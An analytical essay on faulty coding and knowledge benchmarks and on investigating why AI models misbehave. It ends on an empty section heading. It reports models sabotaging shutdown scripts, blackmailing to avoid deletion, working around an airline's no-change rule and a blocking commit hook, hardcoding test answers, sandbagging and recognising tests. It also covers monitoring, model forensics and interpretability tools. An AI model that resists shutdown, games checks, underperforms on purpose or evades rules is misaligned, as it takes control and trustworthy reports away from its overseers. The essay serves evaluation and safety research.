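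The engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%) and found 59.4% of them faulty. That means at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. The true number could be higher, because the engineers did not audit the other 362. They also chose problems that o3 tended to fail, which is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work.

A 16% error rate matters a great deal when scores are high. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems. If those included all 82 faulty ones, faulty problems would account for 86% of the failures. This follows from the base-rate formula, in which a stronger model has a larger share of failures caused by faulty tests.

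The real share is probably lower, because models pass some of the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. If a model that fails 95 problems had solved 31 of the 82, the faulty tests would account for 51 of its failures, or a little over half.

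The solved problems are doubtful as well, because all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task for some problems, so the models had seen those problems in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

### Why false failures can hide a risk

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, where it helped measure how well a model could act on its own. A low score on such a test suggests that the model can't yet do something that would call for stronger safeguards. But if correct solutions fail the test, the model is more capable than its score suggests, and the developer may add those safeguards too late.

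Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards when a model can solve 80% of a set of software problems, but the tests for 16.4% of the problems reject every correct solution. A model that can solve 90% of the problems will score about 75% (0.90 × 83.6%), so the developer won't add the safeguards. The model would have to solve almost 96% of the problems to score 80%.

The original SWE-bench had a much larger error of this kind. GPT-4o, run with the best publicly available software, solved 16% of its problems and 33.2% of those in the screened version. OpenAI also found higher scores when it compared problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible problems. Dropping hard problems along with faulty ones could also explain part of the overall increase.

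Memorised solutions have the opposite effect, making a model look more capable than it is. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because one depends on the tests and the other on each model's training data.

Tests can also accept poor work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. It also gave them the original human solutions as a standard for comparison, since maintainers can be hard to please. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests, and called this fairly reasonable, but OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, is a reason to doubt it. The assumption doesn't affect the results for changes that passed, but it could make the models' total output look worse than it was.

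### SWE-bench Pro and its graders

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The post withdraws the company's earlier recommendation, less than five months after OpenAI had made it. (The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8.)

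An automatic filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents inspected each task and could run its code. They also looked at the surrounding software, because a requirement that seems to be missing may be obvious from nearby code. After a researcher had made the final decisions, 200 tasks counted as broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
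- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. On their judgement, 249 tasks were broken (34.1%).

Withholding the analysis at first was sensible, for the same reason that people should judge an agent's behaviour before they read the rule. But the engineers saw only tasks that were already under suspicion, so the result can't show how often they would have called a sound task broken. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

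If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed many of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Adding 30 points to a score or dividing it by 0.7 would therefore not correct it. Testers have to score the model again on the sound tasks alone.

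Datacurve had audited SWE-bench Pro's graders in May 2026 by reviewing their verdicts on individual attempts. It found 8% false positives (bad solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (good solutions that failed). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that about a third of the reviewed verdicts were wrong, so both percentages are probably shares of all the attempts reviewed. Datacurve published the figures to promote its own competing benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but OpenAI also found extensive faults in SWE-bench Pro after having recommended it.

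A third audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate at least partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that can be passed too easily.

Reviewers can be wrong about whether a test is too strict, so some auditors ask for a demonstration. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems for training agents. To show that a test was too strict, the models had to write a different solution and run it to confirm that the test rejected it. They found this fault in 1,091 tasks (48%), although the two companies' models disagreed about 128 of them. Running the code proves that the test rejects the alternative, but the AI models still had to judge whether the alternative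 was a reasonable solution.

### Using agreement between models to find wrong answers

The grader of a multiple-choice test is little more than an answer key. If several strong models choose the same answer and the key lists a different one, the key may be wrong.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of December 1, 2026, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder checked the answer key of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on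 the other experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

In one question, an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both US net exports and US gross domestic product (GDP) fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds the same amount to American spending as it subtracts from net exports.

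So when all the models agreed against the key, the key was almost always wrong. But the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that experts had previously corrected when reviewing the same questions for a project called MMLU-Redux, so the method missed the other 51 (60%). A single model can prevent unanimity by making the same mistake as the key or by having memorised it.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models make similar mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same and contradicted the key. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with 26 to 27% when the researchers paired answers at random. Faulty keys may explain some of this agreement, because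 two models that both answer correctly when the key is wrong are counted as choosing the same wrong option. Still, the three models' answers are clearly not independent, and neither are those of 12 models from three companies.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) therefore treats such agreement only as a reason to review the answer key. Its manual check of three doubtful science questions found independent support for a wrong key in only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

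Testers can also look for questions that every model gets wrong, whether or not the models agree on an answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with 12 models on a medical test. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw each question with its options and answer key, but not the models' answers. It chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer was told to defend the key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The researchers mixed in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, to check whether the auditor objected to everything.

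| Questions | Number | Objections that stood |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All 12 models right | 60 | 0 |

Only 18 of the 65 answer keys in the first row were plainly wrong. In 22 cases another answer was equally defensible, in 24 the question was ambiguous or flawed, and one key was out of date. The comparison group shows that the auditor wasn't objecting at random. It doesn't rule out that the auditor shares the models' mistaken beliefs, which would lead it to object to the same questions they all got "wrong".

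Human answers avoid that problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. By a strict criterion, an official answer is disputed if at most three of the ten gave it. For one question, the official answer was "photoshop", which only one person had given. Official answers were disputed for 13% of all questions but 53% of those that every model failed.

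Expert review has limits too. The research group Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts write and other experts check. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may have been minor, but expert review had clearly missed many.

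Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* discusses a very hard test whose official answers had been challenged by outside reviewers. Scale AI, one of the companies behind the test, then arranged its own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. These figures depend on the review procedure, because letting a single reviewer reject an answer will produce a higher error rate than requiring a panel to agree.

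Correcting the answer keys sometimes changes how models rank. In the medical test, removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the ranking. However, Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after a correction to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an error rate of up to 5%. When models have similar scores near the top of the scale, a few bad questions can change their order.

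### The airline that didn't allow changes

Agents that deal with customers have to follow a company's policy as well as complete a task, which adds another possible source of error. The software company Sierra makes τ-bench, a series of tests in which an AI agent helps a simulated customer. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first version. In some of these tasks the answer key requires the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail. *SABER* (2025) also found contradictory booking policies, and shopping tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file.

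A subtler problem arose when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on a later version, τ²-bench. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to flights on a basic economy ticket, and the expected answer was a refusal. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the agent found two ways round the rule. It could cancel the booking and make a new one for the desired date, or it could move the customer to a higher cabin and then change the flights. The policy allows cabin changes even for basic economy, and it allows flight changes for every other kind of ticket. The grader marked these answers as failures.

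Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade as a legitimate solution that the benchmark's makers had not anticipated. There is a good case for that view, since the written policy allowed each step and the customer would pay more for the higher cabin. In his newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi also considers the behaviour aligned, provided nobody has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules. He would expect a human employee who noticed the option to take it.

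The argument that it was a fault rests on the policy's purpose. An airline that forbids changes to its cheapest tickets presumably wants to prevent those changes, whether they take one step or two. If an employee can cancel and rebook whenever a customer asks, the rule has no effect. The agent identified that the policy ruled out a direct change and looked for another route to the same result. Anthropic's system card describes this as a conflict with the policy's apparent intent, and the announcement acknowledges that in other contexts a clever path around a restriction could count as reward hacking.

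Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because the ticket is inflexible. A customer who pays for a better cabin and keeps it has paid for flexibility, so the airline may have no reason to object. But according to the system card, the agent could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. The upgrade would then serve only to avoid the rule, and it is hard to believe that any airline would want its staff to offer this. The grader treated both cases alike, so its mark doesn't show whether the agent was being helpful or evading the rule.

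Anthropic then made the policy more explicit by adding that the airline wanted to prevent changes by any route, and the agent stopped using the loopholes. This supports the verdict that the specification was at fault, since the agent complied once the policy stated the airline's intent. But a business can't predict from this result what the agent will do with loopholes that remain open.

Anthropic also corrected several other faults in the airline tasks and tested its models again:

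| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 seemed no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks, but scored 10 points higher on the corrected ones. The loopholes account for an unknown part of this difference, because the corrections also covered other faults. Anthropic made all three models, so it had an interest in the result. It submitted its corrections to the benchmark's creators for inspection, and *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*, published by Sierra, says that Sierra has since adopted fixes from the benchmark's users.

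### Searching written rules for conflicts

An airline policy is short enough to read for loopholes, but AI developers' rules for their models cover far more situations, and nobody can foresee every case in which two rules conflict. Testers can search for these cases by writing scenarios that set one rule against another, giving the scenarios to several models, and reading those on which the models disagree.

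In the booking case, for example, Zvi put the question to several models. Claude Opus 4.5 found the decision difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. They disagreed because the policy forbids one kind of change but permits the steps that lead to it, without explaining whether the ban or the permission matters more.

Models may disagree even when the rules are clear. Developers train their models to different standards, so two models may interpret a clear rule the same way but differ in how readily they follow it. A weaker model may also have missed a sentence. Testers can distinguish between these explanations by asking each model which response the text requires, separately from what it would do. If the models agree on the interpretation but not on the behaviour, the wording is probably clear and the testers should examine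 the models. If they disagree on the interpretation, people who know what the rules were meant to require should judge whether both interpretations are reasonable.

The research on answer keys suggests that agreement among models doesn't prove a rule has no gaps. Models that learned from similar text may fill a gap with the same assumption, which would hide it. For example, every model might assume that "a file" in the rule about deleting files means one of the user's files. The models would then agree perfectly even though the developer hadn't decided what the rule should mean.

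## Behavioural tests: finding out why the model did it

If an audit finds that the task was possible, the grader was right, the environment worked and the rules were consistent, then the model really did something that the people responsible for it didn't want. They still need to know why, because the same action can need different repairs depending on its cause, and the instructions may have encouraged it.

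*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such incidents, gives the hypothetical example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

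### Mistakes and misalignment

The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. A mistake can still be a fault in the model, but some mistakes begin with unclear instructions, and then the instructions need fixing too.

Suppose that in the rerun, where a user's file already has the script's usual name, the agent overwrites and then deletes the file. This is a mistake if the agent never looked at what was in the directory, or if it took a request to tidy up as permission. It is misalignment if the agent recognised the file as the user's, expected the user to object, and went ahead because choosing another name was more trouble.

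It is hard to say what it means for a model to "know" something. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent, but it interprets knowledge broadly, to include the training process as well as the model. Harm that results from a faulty reward or faulty training data therefore counts as misalignment, even if the model did not know what its developers wanted. The narrower definition classes the same harm as a mistake, and is more useful for investigating a single incident because it concerns what the model understood when it acted.

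Some actions fit neither category well. For example, a model may recognise that its instructions forbid something and do it anyway because it believes it is in a game or simulation where nobody can be hurt.

### How an investigation works

The post calls this kind of work model forensics. In *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind it, researchers read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the prompt or the environment to test them.

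1. Save the full message history and a copy of the files, so that the incident can be repeated.
2. Read the model's reasoning in many runs and list possible explanations.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts would happen if something in the situation were different.
4. Make that change and rerun the task many times.
5. Look for agreement between tests that don't share the same weaknesses.

The last step is necessary because nobody has an independent record of the model's motives with which to compare the answer.

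For the agent that overwrote the user's file, the developer might start with these explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't know the file was there | It stops overwriting the file if the task begins with a list of the directory's contents |
| The agent thought the file was its own | It leaves the file alone if the contents are obviously a personal letter |
| The agent thought a request to tidy up covered the file | It leaves the file alone if nobody asks it to tidy up |
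| The agent knew the user would object but wanted to save effort | It overwrites the file less often if another name is just as easy to use |

A change to the prompt can do more than the investigator intended. A list of the directory's contents shows the agent that the file exists, but it may also remind the agent to be careful. One motive can also mask the effect of another. Investigators studied Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a setting where it sometimes warned investors about a company's surveillance work in Myanmar. Moving the company to Sweden only reduced the rate of warnings from 65% to 59%. After the investigators had removed several other reasons for concern, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who changed only the country would have concluded that it didn't matter.

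Long runs need a different technique, because the decisive turn could be anywhere. Investigators can restart the model from the middle of the run and see whether the bad action still usually follows. If it does, the cause is probably in the first half, and they can repeat the test on that half. If a single turn caused the bad action, six rounds would find it in a run of 64 turns.

These tests assume the incident can be repeated, which the post describes as a big assumption. The model may have used live websites or services that have since changed. Testing also takes a lot of time, so a company can investigate only a few of the incidents its monitoring flags.

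### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The best worked example in the post is about an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to improve type checking in a software library. Type checking tests whether each part of the code receives the kind of value it expects, such as a number or text. The model had to install a program that runs the type checker before each commit (a recorded change to the project) and blocks the commit if the checker finds errors. It then had to commit a small file.

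The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the model's own commit. The model could fix all the errors or use a workaround that violated its instructions. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes included the claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The investigators first tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix. They reduced the number of errors, and the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. If the model had thought that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes advise against fixing them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

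The first result might also mean that the model gave up when the task became too difficult, since such a model would also do better with fewer errors. The remarks about effort make laziness more likely but don't rule this out. The third-person answers show that the model could work out what the user wanted, but not that it had this in mind when it acted. In another investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When investigators continued the run and asked the model whether this was legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they asked in the third person.

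The next test was for misalignment. If the model knew that the user would disapprove of the workaround, it might try to hide it. The investigators let the model choose how broadly its work would be reviewed, and only a broad review would expose the workaround. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose a narrow review more often after using one than after fixing the errors properly, but Kimi did not.

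The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but says this could easily be wrong. The model may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it.

A short calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. If a model that knew would try to hide its work in this test 90% of the time, and one that didn't know never would, finding no cover-up reduces the chance to about 1%. If a model that knew would hide its work only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Investigators can estimate this rate by running the test on a model they know is hiding something. The post recommends that investigators who haven't done this change their minds very little when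 a prediction fails.

### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfere with attempts to turn them off. It gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still did so in some runs after Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down".

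Many readers saw this as a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were to blame, because the models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team built a similar environment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the instructions said | Runs in which the model immediately asked for the next problem |
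|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

Under this strict measure, a model that tried to save its answers before the shutdown counted as not complying, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs.

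Whenever the model failed to comply in the second version, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The model always complied when the team sent the message only after it had submitted its answers. The instructions that stated the priority also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, although it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

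The new instructions changed the priority, but they also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. This extra explanation may account for some of the improvement from 84% to 100%.

Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, with less success. One version said allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown program. DeepMind's team tried this wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. Palisade also found that all the models it tested resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This is some evidence for self-preservation, though Palisade's researchers thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction.

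Palisade's researchers then repeated the work on a much larger scale. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to complete their task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

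An instruction not to interfere can leave open what should happen to the unfinished task, so the 97% doesn't contradict DeepMind's result. But Palisade's earlier wording did specify the priority, and some models still resisted, so unclear priorities can't be the whole explanation. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving the instruction doesn't make it less clear, so something other than its meaning must have affected the models.

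### Why obeying a clearer instruction doesn't prove that the old one was ambiguous

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that if a model stops misbehaving after someone clarifies its instructions, ambiguity is one reasonable explanation for the earlier behaviour. But a clearer instruction is usually also more forceful, so the model may instead have understood the original instruction and ignored it.

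Let p be the model's confidence that the user wants the shutdown to go ahead even if the task is unfinished, w the weight it gives to that wish, and t the weight it gives to finishing the task. Suppose the model allows the shutdown if

p × w > t.

With t = 5, a model that is unsure what the user wants might have p = 0.4 and w = 10. The product is 4, so it resists. A clear instruction raises p to 1 and the product to 10, so it complies. Another model might understand what the user wants, with p = 1, but care too little about it, with w = 4. It also resists, and it complies if an emphatic instruction raises w to 10. The two models behave identically before and after the instruction, although only the first was confused.

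Other experiments can help separate confusion from unwillingness. The investigator can show the model the original instructions in a new conversation and ask what the user would want. If it always answers correctly, confusion is less likely. The investigator can also add emphasis, such as capital letters, without adding information. This should improve compliance more in an unwilling model than in a confused one. Finally, the investigator can forbid one way of avoiding shutdown and see whether the model uses another.

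In the online discussion that followed, critics of DeepMind's conclusion argued that the model had inferred that being shut down would prevent it from finishing its task, and that almost any task gives a model the same reason to resist. They said an instruction about shutdown would stop this one behaviour, but the same reasoning could still lead to other harmful actions that nobody had thought to forbid. A defender of the result replied that a goal that comes only from the current instructions is much less worrying than one a model carries from task to task, because developers can limit the first kind in plain language.

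The disagreement is largely about how general such an instruction can be. If "follow the user's intent above all else" were enough, developers wouldn't need to foresee every bad action. The defender conceded that that instruction probably wouldn't have been enough here, because the model didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation.

### Other cases with innocent explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming cause. In the best-known case, models blackmailed people who planned to delete them. A line in the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed this line, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

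The line clearly caused much of the blackmail. But the model still blackmailed someone in nearly one run in five without it, and removing the line doesn't explain those runs. Macar and colleagues found separately that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed, which suggests some other motive was involved. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though newer simulated deployments still reveal concerning behaviour.

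Some of the other cases leave similar doubts:

| Behaviour | Explanation in the post | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers had planted defamatory text about Anthropic in the real ones | It took the text for an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore | Ignoring a planted text doesn't require inventing a replacement |
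| Gemini 3 Pro used a forbidden tool when the permitted one was broken | It stopped once the instructions said what to do if the tool failed | It may have understood the original rule and given it too little weight |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote known test answers into its solution | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was doing this, so it had shown poor judgement | It may have expected someone to read the notes |
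| DeepSeek R1 did badly on purpose in a maths test | It read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to score low | It may have wanted to avoid those consequences |

The explanations in the middle column may all be right. In some cases the investigators did more work than a table can show, and it would be unreasonable to reject an innocent explanation just because a sinister one is conceivable. But the ten cases in the post were chosen to show that innocent explanations are common, so they can't be used to estimate how common such explanations are.

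Behaviour with an "innocent" explanation can still be harmful. One of the ten concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which took overly aggressive actions because it was so determined to complete its user's task. If such a model deletes a company's database, the company will care more about preventing a recurrence than about the motive. Some of the Gemini models also recognised that they were being tested for a particular kind of misconduct and deliberately committed it, apparently to play along. That is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell a test from real use.

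Knowing when a behaviour stops can also be informative. The post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompts did little to stop it. When the model played against a human instead, most of the cheating stopped. It would have been more worrying if playing against a person had made no difference.

### A study of 23 models

Single investigations tend to concern the incidents that attracted the most attention. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) also varied the circumstances, but they tested 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 runs. They measured "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that people would disapprove of. They avoided the word "misaligned" because other explanations were often plausible.

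They varied 12 features of the situation independently of one another. Six were strategic, in that they affected what a model with its own goals could gain from misbehaving, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and those of the company. The other six, such as the date and instructions to consult people, were not. For each model and environment, a formula combined the effects:

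log(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is the starting level and each c is the effect of one feature F. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and one of 33% to 50%.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour, with the strategic share between 30% and 70% for most models. Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and that of the humans, each multiplied the odds of the behaviour by roughly 1.5. Instructions to avoid unwanted actions or to consult people also had large effects. By comparison, the single line in the blackmail prompt multiplied the odds by about 28. The study's reasoning instructions included an almost identical line, but they were not among the four most influential features. The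 effect of a sentence in one scenario therefore does not reliably predict its effect in another.

UK AISI interprets the results as supporting the view that earlier one-off incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. It acknowledges that choosing different features could have given a different split, and that nobody knows why conflicts have this effect. A conflict may give the model a reason to act against people, or it may just draw the model's attention to the opportunity.

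In one environment, models had to review transcripts of copies of themselves and recommend stopping the copies' deployment if any had cheated. The graders recorded unsanctioned behaviour in 51% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that many models had often not read all the transcripts, so a high rate can misleadingly suggest that models were protecting their copies. The differences between models fit the incomplete reading explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest models, failed in almost every run and GPT-5 never did.

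Another environment tested whether a model would send an email for its user opposing a purchase of computer chips. Many models that failed to send it had asked the user for clarification first. When the researchers excluded these two environments and two others with ambiguous results, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. This weakens one of the study's more worrying findings, that capable models are especially sensitive to such conflicts.

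Järviniemi and colleagues also describe how the usual way of building these tests can mislead. Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare that their first environments typically produced none, so they had to modify them until some appeared. Suppose a team starts with a scenario that threatens the model and adjusts it until the model misbehaves. If the team then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat was irrelevant, because the team tuned everything else with the threat present. To reduce this problem, the researchers tried out their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. Their environments were still designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use.

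### Reading the model's reasoning and its internal activity

Different motives can produce the same action, so investigators can't identify the motive from behaviour alone. A model's written reasoning narrows the possibilities, and without it they would often not know what to test. But the reasoning may leave out what influenced the model, or justify a choice the model had already made. When Palisade asked models to explain their behaviour in the shutdown tests, one reported that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, although it had been told the opposite.

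A model may also write that it suspects it is being tested. In the environment with the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 never recommended deployment when it should not have, but it expressed or considered this suspicion in 47% of runs. Its perfect record is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it thought the decision was real. In practice, test results can also fail to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment that Claude Mythos 5 showed in a 2026 cybersecurity test.

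Researchers hope to get past these problems by examining the numbers that a model computes internally while it works. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three tools that translate this activity into words or recognisable features. They first built CHIVE, a system that investigates unexpected behaviour automatically:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
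2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI investigator makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measures how each affects the behaviour.
4. A separate judge assesses how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the names of a function's inputs misled it. If so, renaming the inputs should prevent the error, which anyone can check by running the model again.

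The researchers then gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. Predictors that could also use one of the three tools did no better than a predictor that had only read the transcript. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three model families.

The tools sometimes helped, as with Gemma's error, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but almost never stated that the feature had caused the behaviour. Both were already visible in the transcript.

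Developers' reports on new models sometimes use such tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as "the model thought that bypassing its permissions was legitimate". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, and the tools provide limited evidence for that. Most of the behaviours in their study were simple, and the tools may do better with something like deliberate deception. Until someone demonstrates this, the researchers would treat causal claims that rest on the tools as only suggestive.

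### How much evidence a claim about motive needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like misconduct in AI models often claims more than its experiments support. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | Example from the shutdown tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model does this, at this rate, in this setting | The model disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs |
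| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use | Operators of real systems couldn't stop the model when they needed to |
| Causal | This is why the model does it | The model resists because it wants to survive, and experiments have excluded other reasons |

The second and third examples are hypothetical. Gupta and colleagues think the shutdown experiments have not yet distinguished self-preservation from ambiguous instructions or an urge to finish the task. They would also require causal evidence for any claim about a model's intentions, including claims that clear it, so "the model was only confused" needs the same kind of experiment as "the model was scheming".

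Even a behavioural claim can depend on the method of measurement. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers from models with a suspected tendency to misbehave, changing only the AI judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The share of answers judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation, and a misaligned model could do great damage while researchers argue about its motives. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and reporting. They object only to describing uncertain findings as settled, because repeated exaggeration would make people less likely to believe a real warning.

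A capable misaligned model would probably misbehave where it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that such cases will be especially hard to prove, because investigators have so often found innocent explanations before. A developer who restricts a model only after proving bad intent would therefore be slowest to act against the models best at hiding it.

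## Cases in which the test was blamed first and the model was also at fault

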